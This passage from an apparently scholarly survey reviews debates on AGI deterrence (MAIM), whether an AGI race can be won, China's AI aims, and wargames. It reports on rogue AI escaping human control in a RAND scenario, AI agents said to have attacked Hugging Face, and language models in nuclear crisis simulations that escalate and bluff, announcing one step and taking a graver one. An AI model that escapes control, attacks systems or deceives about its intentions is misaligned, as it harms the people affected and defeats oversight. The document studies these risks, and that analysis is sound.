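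Timing also complicates Fearon's argument. He accepts that countermeasures take time and depend on politics. Attackers also have to build their weapons, but if an intelligence explosion shortened that work from years to months, the defender might not catch up. His case is strongest against the idea that leaders could be *confident* of disarming a rival, and they would need to be very confident with cities at stake.

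Fearon is more worried about terrorism than about conquest. He observes that more than one of the world's eight billion people would release a deadly engineered disease if AGI made that easy. Hendrycks and colleagues share this fear and want governments to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists. Fearon thinks Washington and Beijing could have a common interest here, though he expects the monitoring to be very difficult because so much of the same biology is useful in medicine.

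### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not agree with him. Mueller, who helped write RAND's response to Hendrycks, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to become invincible may attack anyway.

Fearon addresses part of this problem. He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely because few leaders would see enough to gain from it. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Mueller, however, is most concerned about an attack on a rival's AI programme rather than its missiles. Leaders who trust their own submarines to deter a nuclear attack could still sabotage a foreign data centre if they feared economic decline or pressure over Taiwan.

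Mueller also suggests that China might not want to attack at all, because sabotage would destroy work that its leaders might prefer to copy. They could let American companies reach AGI first, then steal what those companies learned and try to use it better.

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups: protecting the AI industry, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. These can conflict, because a country that hardens its data centres also becomes harder to restrain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore warn against protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, whereas Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could harden its projects and promise massive retaliation. Citing *Superintelligence Strategy*, Mueller mentions deliberate vulnerability as a possible form of reassurance. He doubts that it would be easy, since many private companies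 own the American AI industry and its size makes it difficult to attack.

His advice conflicts with MAIM more fundamentally. He wants the leader in a race to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do, so that an insecure rival doesn't panic. MAIM works only if governments believe superintelligence could be decisive, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope governments will come to regard a bid for it as a grave escalation.

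### Moving faster or more carefully

Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes in the years before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She starts from Jervis's security dilemma and argues that uncertainty, rather than power, leads states to miscalculate. A faster race that rivals could observe might therefore be safer than a slow, secretive one. Once developed, AGI could help by showing leaders how an adversary was likely to interpret a blockade or sanctions.

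Her conclusion depends on companies and governments revealing a moderate amount about their progress, such as test results and computing power. She admits that a state gains by hiding its work while others reveal theirs. Openness reduces private information, but that is only one of the problems that Fearon identified in 1995. A state that can see that its rival will soon be much stronger still has a commitment problem, and seeing the shift coming may give it more reason to attack.

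Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say the company may relax its safeguards if competitors do so. Companies that once tested some models for many months before release now often report external testing that lasted days or weeks. Better procedures could explain part of the change, but they should also let fewer known faults reach the public. Brundage notes that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

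He expects competition to make several kinds of crisis more likely. One is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also fears a pre-emptive war. Nuclear deterrence took years of diplomacy to stabilize after 1945, but he thinks AI could change the strategic situation in weeks.

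Much of the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage comes from their different forecasts. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so faster development could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, the uncertain period is already short, so moving faster would shorten it only slightly and leave less time for testing. Kreps's proposal would be easier to defend if transparency came before acceleration.

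### Arms control and the AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe think arms control over AI itself is hopeless. They place AI in a "dead zone" for inspections because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. They propose instead to make the military uses of AI recognisable. Armies could run their AI on separate networks with distinct hardware, or add a digital mark that identifies a system as military.

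Political choices have made similar technologies easier to distinguish before. Long-range missiles and space rockets looked much alike in the early 1960s. Then the superpowers put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. The two became easy to tell apart, although nobody had made these choices to help inspectors.

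A small group of leading states and companies would enforce the new rules as an "AI cartel". Countries outside the group would have to follow the rules to receive military AI or security guarantees, and companies would join to keep their access to rich markets. But a state could hide a weapon by leaving off its label, and the cartel would need some other way to find it.

Brundage wants inspections of the AI projects, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one model. Vaynman and Volpe call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. The editors write that the authors "broadly agree" that traditional arms control is unsuitable, but this summary obscures a factual dispute. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks the choke points that let one power control a technology. Brundage says that advanced chip production is highly concentrated and that inspectors could use this to track computing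 power. Specialists in AI hardware could do more to settle this dispute than either side's theory of arms control could.

Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no country will get far enough ahead to reshape the world and that companies will keep announcing their breakthroughs. If they're right, there will be time to build a cartel. But they exclude the fast, secret intelligence explosion that most worries AI safety researchers, and so say little about how a cartel would cope with one.

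### Deterrence without control

Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". Fearon includes AI systems that themselves threaten security in his list of five possible dangers, but writes that he has no considered view on them. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI will start wars by itself as unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. Kreps discusses AI errors that mislead decision-makers, but treats AGI as a tool. Of the papers' authors, Brundage discusses loss of control most directly.

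The omission matters for Fearon's conclusion because secure nuclear weapons may remove a state's fear of conquest, but they don't stop a rival's AI from escaping by accident. His criticism therefore applies to only half of Hendrycks and colleagues' first premise. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a developer's allies would have reason to be alarmed by a recursion.

Nuclear deterrence also works by frightening leaders who have cities to lose. An AI system that had escaped control might not care about those cities, and Brundage doubts that AI would hold back from escalation as people do. Some of Fearon's countermeasures could make this problem worse. He suggests that a state worried about hacked communications could programme its missiles before launch and cut contact with them, which he admits would be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions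 to a machine, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Still, including loss of control in the analysis doesn't determine which policy to recommend. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend threats of sabotage, while Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger just as seriously, want the United States to improve safety, cooperate where it can and avoid provoking a race. Fearon also opposes an all-out race, and accepting their view of the risk would probably strengthen his opposition.

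### Who moved and who borrowed

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled the name MAIM on MAD, but their paper paid less attention to the difference in nuclear strategy between punishing an attack and disabling a project before it succeeds. In a later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja explain that difference and ask which conditions of nuclear deterrence MAIM needs, which brings them to the third grade of engagement. They also defend a more modest claim, that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence. This is the closest anyone in the debate comes to changing their view, but they present it as a clarification, and Khoja recommended the essay as perhaps a better argument for AI deterrence than the original paper.

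Their critics on the AI side applied deterrence theory just as carefully. Wildeford and Delaney worked through its conditions, though Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the two critics tested MAIM as if it depended on retaliation. Delaney later returned to the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper breaks the argument into three claims and reviews the case for and against each. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* takes its conditions for deterrence partly from Mazarr, one of the RAND analysts who had criticised the proposal, and finds that MAIM doesn't meet them. Brundage also reaches the third grade of engagement when he looks for inspection methods that would meet the requirements of arms control theory.

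The political scientists applied the AI researchers' ideas less evenly. Fearon draws on computer science to ask what superintelligence could and could not do, but only mentions the problem of controlling it. Mueller includes self-improvement in his definition of AGI, but mostly studies what leaders might believe about AGI. None of the political scientists reports changing their views because of AI safety research. They had little chance to do so in print, because the editors published the five papers largely as submitted, without replies from the other authors.

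## The debate over whether there is an AGI race to win

A government has good reason to sabotage a rival's AGI project only if being first would decide something important. Many AI researchers expect that it would, but many foreign-policy experts reply that the race has no finish line and that the country that uses AI best will gain more than the one that invents it. Both communities are divided, though. Some of the sharpest critics of the race work on AI safety, and some former national-security officials want the United States to get as far ahead as it can.

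### The case for a decisive race

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that there is a race to win in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to squeeze a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power (which Fearon denies). If the intelligence explosion were very fast, a lead of a few months might be enough, because superhuman hackers could disable an enemy's forces before anyone had built a new weapon.

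Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of the lead on safety works only if the lead is long. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check its systems, but a country two months ahead would not dare to. He doubts that a treaty between close rivals would hold. Any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good, so it would be tempted to cheat. He also warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, which would remove the danger of a coup and might make the regime permanent.

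In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military AI. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might then make their lead last, because AI systems can help build smarter ones. Amodei wrote in a footnote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

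Amodei took the terms "unipolar" and "bipolar" from international relations, where scholars have argued for decades about which arrangement makes war more likely. His essay doesn't mention that debate, so it reaches only the second grade of engagement. By June 2026 he was less cautious about how much a lead would matter. In a later essay, on AI policy, he compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

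Both men's arguments depend on the same five premises:

1. AI can speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself.
2. Rivals cannot copy the leader's work quickly enough to stay close.
3. The leader can turn better AI into military and economic power before its rivals catch up.
4. A Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one, and perhaps irreversible.
5. The winner can control what it has built.

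In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that these premises are in tension. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and logistics, it is hard to see why the United States should expect to stay in control of it.

### Ding's case for diffusion

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that people who study the rise and fall of powerful countries pay too much attention to invention. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting large profits before others catch up. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies, which are used across the whole economy, matter more. Their benefits come late, after thousands of firms have worked out how to use them. A country gains most if it has plenty of ordinary engineers who can do that work, whether or not it invented the technology.

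One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals, the most admired new industry of the time, and dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding's explanation begins with machine tools. American workshops learned to cut metal parts so precisely that any part would fit any gun of the same model. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars then used the same kinds of lathes and milling machines. Each industry needed mechanics who could adapt the machines to its own products, and American colleges and technical schools trained them in large numbers. Common standards, such as those for screw threads, helped firms use one another's parts.

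Britain had pioneered many machine tools, so American inventiveness can't explain the difference. Germany had excellent chemists, but improvements in dye-making did little to help manufacturers of goods such as bicycles. The case is strong evidence that leading a glamorous industry is not enough. It is weaker evidence that engineering skill was the main cause of America's rise, because the country also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources. There have been only a few industrial revolutions to compare it with.

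If AI follows this pattern, the important changes will take decades, so a lead of a few months in building the best model will hardly matter.

### Several races instead of one

Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, divides the contest into several races. He and Jim Mitre of RAND described them in "The Real AI Race", a *Foreign Affairs* article of July 2025. Kahl listed five in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast with the foreign-policy analyst Christopher Chivvis. Six months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) divided the competition into four "fronts", most of which match Kahl's races.

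| Kahl's five races | Closest of Anthropic's fronts |
|---|---|
| Building the most capable models | Intelligence |
| Using AI throughout the economy | Domestic adoption |
| Supplying AI to other countries | Global distribution |
| Using AI in government, especially national security | Domestic adoption |
| A race to the bottom, which Kahl wants to avoid | None |

Anthropic's remaining front is resilience, a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI disrupts its economy. The company also accepts that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. The resemblance may be partly due to personal contact, since Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, served in the Biden administration with Kahl. Amodei also thanked Allan Dafoe and Richard Fontaine, who heads a Washington think tank, for comments on his June essay.

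The two lists still lead to different priorities. Anthropic calls intelligence the most important front because it expects the best models to drive success on the others. Kahl thinks the United States leads in building models, but that in almost every other race China is either much closer or ahead. He also distinguishes competing from winning, since Washington agrees that it should compete with China but not on what outcome it wants. A few of his colleagues hope to contain the Chinese government until it collapses, which Kahl considers unrealistic and probably reckless.

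According to Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, participants at an October 2025 conference went further, calling the "AGI race" ill-defined, with shifting timelines and no clear definition of victory. They thought the likely winner would be the country that spread AI best through its economy and government. They preferred to track things they could measure, such as computing power, secure energy supplies and access to critical minerals. They expected AGI to arrive gradually and reinforce the existing balance of power.

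The conference took place at Perry World House, whose director, Michael Horowitz, is a leading critic of the race. Ten days earlier, he and Lauren Kahn had published "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" in *Foreign Affairs*. The participants' agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. Their conclusions also fit poorly with the conference report's definition of AGI, which includes the ability to improve itself. Self-improvement is the feature most likely to make AGI arrive suddenly, but Henry and Shattuck give no argument that it will be slow. On the scale of engagement, they mention the AI researchers' main idea but don't use it.

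People who agree that diffusion matters most can still disagree about who is ahead. Henry and Shattuck say China is ahead because its public trusts AI more and its government pushes ministries and firms to use it. Ding argued in a 2023 article that China was much worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

### Whether AI could spread itself

Ding's mechanism depends on a shortage of skilled people. If an AI system could do an engineer's work, a country could change its factories and offices by running more copies of the system, without first training a generation of engineers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage of about nine to one in computing power will increasingly become an advantage in labour. More chips would mean more AI researchers and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. The country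 with the most computing power might then win at both invention and diffusion, and Ding's distinction between them would matter much less.

China's difficulties lend this some support, because a country that copies an AI engineer still needs the computing power to run it. Chhabra said in the summer of 2026 that Chinese companies were struggling to meet demand for their newest models because they lacked chips.

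But the speed of adoption depends on more than skill. Suppose a hospital needs three months of software work to install an AI system and nine months for approvals, new equipment and training. If AI does the software work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over nine months. Amodei seems to recognise the problem. In his June essay he urges drug regulators to prepare standards for AI-based methods now, so that they don't keep requiring unnecessary tests once those methods work. Henry and Shattuck expect similar delays in armed forces.

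Anthropic claims that a government could deploy new military AI capabilities in weeks rather than years. That is plausible for finding software vulnerabilities, where the product is itself software. It might also hold for coordinating drones that an army already owns. It is much less plausible for capabilities that need new ships or missile defences, unless robots also make construction much faster. AI would therefore weaken Ding's argument most in cyber conflict.

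### What the evidence from 2026 shows

In June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a report on how much AI had begun to speed up AI research. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, models could handle only tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, but later models could manage tasks of about 12 hours, with the length doubling roughly every four months. The summary also says that a new model, Mythos Preview, made a piece of code run 52 times faster. It wrongly implies that a skilled person could match this in four to eight hours, when a person would normally achieve a speed-up of about four times in that period.

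These results seriously challenge the assumption that AI will improve slowly. But the tasks are mostly programming problems whose results a computer can check, unlike much of the work of running an economy or an army. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the report as arguably the most important recent development in the company's dealings with Washington. The council's survey that spring had included no questions about self-improving AI.

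The size of the American lead gives a more direct test. If self-improvement were already pulling the leader further ahead, the lead should have grown, but estimates of it have changed little. In November 2025, Kahl put it at about six months. In the summer of 2026, he interviewed Chhabra and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, for the Stanford podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Chhabra said six to nine months and Baker said about six. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* later estimated six to seven months.

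People who think the race could be decisive have two good replies. The first is that Chinese companies stay close by copying American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be around 18 months without this copying, and ChinaTalk estimates 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work at all. The second is that six months of progress may now bring larger improvements than it used to, so the gap in what the models can do could be growing even though the gap in months is not.

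A large advantage in computing power would not by itself produce a growing lead. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a country with a ninth of its rival's computing power would reach each result about 19 months later. That delay would stay the same, or shrink if both countries kept adding chips. It would grow only if the leader's methods improved faster than its rival's. Anthropic expects this to happen, because more chips allow more experiments and, increasingly, more AI systems doing research. Whether the lead grows then depends on how much this speeds up the leader's research and how easily a rival can copy the results.

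If a century of military progress takes ten years, as in Aschenbrenner's own figures, technology is moving at ten times its normal speed, and a lead of six to nine months is worth five to seven and a half years of ordinary progress. To match the 20-to-30-year lead he sees in the Gulf War, a country six months ahead would need progress at 40 to 60 times the normal speed, while a country two years ahead would need 10 to 15 times. The argument is therefore much stronger for the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic has set as a goal than for the lead it says America has now.

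Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows that a lead of a few months can still be valuable. Anthropic gave selected partners early access in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and Firefox's developers fixed more flaws that month than in all of 2025. A hostile government with the same head start could have used the model to attack. But having the model first did not let the United States dictate terms to China.

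### What China wants from AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI, and wrote that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that current methods would produce it soon. China's leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, and the "AI Plus" initiative encouraged its use across the country. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that she saw little evidence that the leadership shared Silicon Valley's expectations. A few companies, such as DeepSeek, were betting on building ever larger systems.

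Anthropic sees the same initiative as part of a bid for leadership. The company cites tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips, and the Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. Chhabra notes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, has held a session on AI, and that Xi Jinping has been clear that AI is strategically important.

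These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chhabra's evidence shows that Chinese leaders want to be strong in AI, but they can want that without expecting AGI. The lack of a giant AGI project doesn't show that they don't want one, because American export controls would make it very difficult. And most of the evidence that Chinese leaders don't expect AGI dates from before the advances of 2026. Aschenbrenner predicted that they would change their minds as AI's economic effects became obvious. This prediction deserves some caution, because *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

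Two critics of the race, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, find AI Plus reassuring because it suggests that China is not trying to reach AGI first. But if Ding, another critic, is right about how countries rise, a China that spreads AI effectively through its economy could be a more serious competitor than one that gambles on AGI.

### Dissent within the AI safety community

Toner objects to the race metaphor because it implies that whoever crosses the finish line first wins and second place is worthless. She says that some people in AI think the finish line is self-improving AI, and she accepts that it could turn out that way. But AI might instead improve step by step and spread through many uses, and the competition would then continue. She thinks it is risky to treat a winner-takes-all race as obvious, because some decisions with serious downsides then look obviously right. President Trump's remark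 that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*, excludes the possibility of a competition that continues without a winner.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are more suspicious of the people who talk about a race. They argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation and to ask for energy projects and access to copyrighted data. The companies do have a commercial motive, including Anthropic, which recommends restrictions on chips and distillation that would hold back its competitors. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence about Chinese policy is a better reason to doubt the race than the companies' interests are.

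The premise about an authoritarian winner has also drawn criticism. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, disputes Amodei's inference that a government that represses its own citizens also threatens other countries. The essay is right that repression alone doesn't show such a threat, but Kahl offers evidence that doesn't depend on this inference, including Chinese malware in American infrastructure and China's claims to territory that America's allies also claim. Amodei also thinks that others besides Beijing could abuse AI. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranks AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments.

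Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism", but many realists in international relations would expect other states to join forces against a country that was about to dominate them. American allies might also resent depending on one country's AI. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example is also selective. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021, because governments fight most wars for limited aims and will accept only limited losses. Superintelligence could reduce those losses, but a government would still have to decide what to do with a country it had defeated.

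Amodei himself changed course in September 2026, when he called on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI was starting to help build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This was a real change of mind, but neither reason comes from foreign-policy thinking, so it does not count as the fourth grade of engagement. He still insisted that China must not overtake the United States.

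He also thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the current American lead. ChinaTalk argues that the lead would probably survive a slowdown, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, which no plausible lead can provide. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, so even he accepts that a country could lose the race.

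Amodei's proposal combined restraint at home with tighter limits on the chips China can buy. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Jervis's account of the security dilemma predicts this reaction. Chinese leaders cannot tell whether the United States wants its lead for safety or for dominance, and Amodei's essays give them reason to believe either.

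## Wargames and simulated crises

In a wargame, players act as governments or companies in an invented crisis and have to choose a response, often alongside people from other professions. Most exercises on advanced AI are tabletop exercises, in which players talk through their decisions while a facilitator gives them new information. Wargames make it harder to avoid questions that experts can leave open in writing. A foreign-policy expert can write about the race with China without deciding how fast AI will improve, and an AI researcher can describe an intelligence explosion without deciding how Beijing would respond to it.

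### Intelligence Rising

Researchers who study AI risk created Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act for the United States, China or AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators oversaw 43 games over four years and noticed several recurring patterns. Racing made the simulated world less stable, and cooperation between countries was very important for avoiding catastrophe. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. AI could improve very suddenly and transform the rest of the game.

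The friction between companies and governments is probably the most useful of these patterns, because the basic race models treat a state and its companies as one player. The sudden improvements are weaker evidence, because a game's designers decide how fast AI can advance and what happens to a careless developer. Players who run into an intelligence explosion mostly learn what the designers consider possible. The facilitators also drew the patterns from their experience, and people who have run a game dozens of times may see what they expected.

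### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND adapted its AGI exercises from an older "Day After" format. Girven, one of the researchers involved, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

In one of these scenarios, players face the question that divides experts on the AGI race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players advised the American president. They first heard that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support. The players had to judge for themselves whether to believe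 either claim.

The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected one wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American companies. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

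The players probably brought most of these beliefs with them. The exercise shows which beliefs go with which advice, but not that the beliefs produced the advice, since someone who already wanted a deal with China had a reason to stress the dangers of AI. Still, players from both camps agreed that the government should be able to work out quickly whether a claim to have reached AGI was true and how long any advantage would last.

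*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another RAND scenario, in which an AI system has already escaped human control when the game begins. RAND chose the players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, and they needed no preparation. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator played the national security adviser.

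The crisis began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents with no known motives had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players wanted to respond to China, terrorists and a rogue AI in incompatible ways, so they considered it very important to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible by that stage.

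A deterrence expert could contribute little in this crisis, because nobody knows what the agents want or would fear losing. The players turned to defence instead. They asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure and for experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system at short notice, probably with help from AI companies. They also wanted a plan for finding infected machines, including robots, and shutting them down.

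RAND wrote the AI's escape into the scenario, so the players' answers don't show how likely they thought it was. They do show that experienced people can reason about loss of control when given a concrete case. The scenario may have seemed more far-fetched when RAND published the report in October 2025 than after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

Donors to the centre that ran the exercise include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both prominent supporters of AI safety research. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but their support may help explain why the centre chose to simulate a robot insurgency.

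RAND continued the series in 2026 with an exercise on biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities identified in the exercise, such as monitoring the spread of dangerous technology, earlier warning of outbreaks and better intelligence. People who work on nuclear proliferation would recognise most of these. The foreign-policy establishment has more tools ready for dealing with people who misuse AI than for dealing with AI that acts on its own.

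RAND's repeated runs are an advantage, but it has made limited use of them. Smith and colleagues collected the issues that players raised but put off looking for trends until RAND had run each scenario more times. A tally of each group's recommendations would help show how much the results depended on who was playing.

### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants discussed possible futures that CIGI's researchers had described in a background paper, but did not play them out as a game with moves. They could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

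In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota built these futures by combining five rates of progress, two levels of human control, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, two or one). They chose five of the 30 combinations for 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Much like today's, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | More advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
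| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Extremely fast war |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence outside human control | Human extinction |

The list gives equal weight to both communities' fears, which few of the published papers do. But its designers left out every future in which AI was still at roughly human level in 2030, because they expected AGI to lead to superintelligence almost at once. This choice favours one side, since anyone in Ottawa who expected a gradual arrival, as the Perry World House participants did later that year, had no scenario that reflected that view.

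Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they preferred extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They also included superintelligence under human control because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, though they think such control is highly unlikely.

They mainly recommend that governments prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years, which they think would be justified even if the chance were only 5%. They also pass on proposals from participants. One is to prevent anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Another is for rival powers to consider agreed procedures for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", with a footnote to Hendrycks's deterrence proposal. The final text doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's view, so it doesn't show that Canadian intelligence officials support all of this.

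### Language models as heads of state

Some researchers have replaced human players with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues placed several models in simplified conflicts and found that they tended to escalate. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was presented. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider worked with AI researchers on both studies, which makes them rare examples of collaboration between the two fields.

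Payne (2026), the strategy scholar who was an early exception to IR's silence on AI, objects in *AI Arms and Influence* that such studies usually ask for a single decision or use very simple payoffs, so players cannot build a reputation or learn from each other. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

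For the players' options, Payne adapted the escalation ladder that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Kahn arranged the possible steps in a crisis on 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war, to show that leaders could stop at many points along the way. Payne reduced them to 30 and gave each a score. Some of them are:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
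| Return to the starting position | 0 |
| Major conventional operations | 80 |
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 125 |
| First use of tactical nuclear weapons | 450 |
| Expanded nuclear campaign | 725 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 850 |
| Final nuclear warning | 950 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 |

The models saw the descriptions but not the scores. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne measured bluffing by subtracting the score of the announced step from the score of the actual one. In the last turn of one game, Claude announced a step worth 175 and took one worth 850. He measured misperception, one of Jervis's main subjects, by comparing each prediction with what the rival did. In games without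 a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points and Gemini's by 149.

These averages are less exact than they look. Kahn's ladder ranks the steps of escalation but doesn't measure the distance between them. On Payne's scale, going from the starting position to major conventional operations adds 80 points, while going from one nuclear threat to a graver one adds 100. A model that failed to predict a large conventional war could therefore have a smaller error than one that predicted the wrong nuclear threat.

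### What the models did

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. It was so restrained in open-ended games that rival models came to ignore it, but it escalated sharply when a deadline made defeat certain. Against Claude, it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, three wins and three losses would split this way by chance about one time in 20. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

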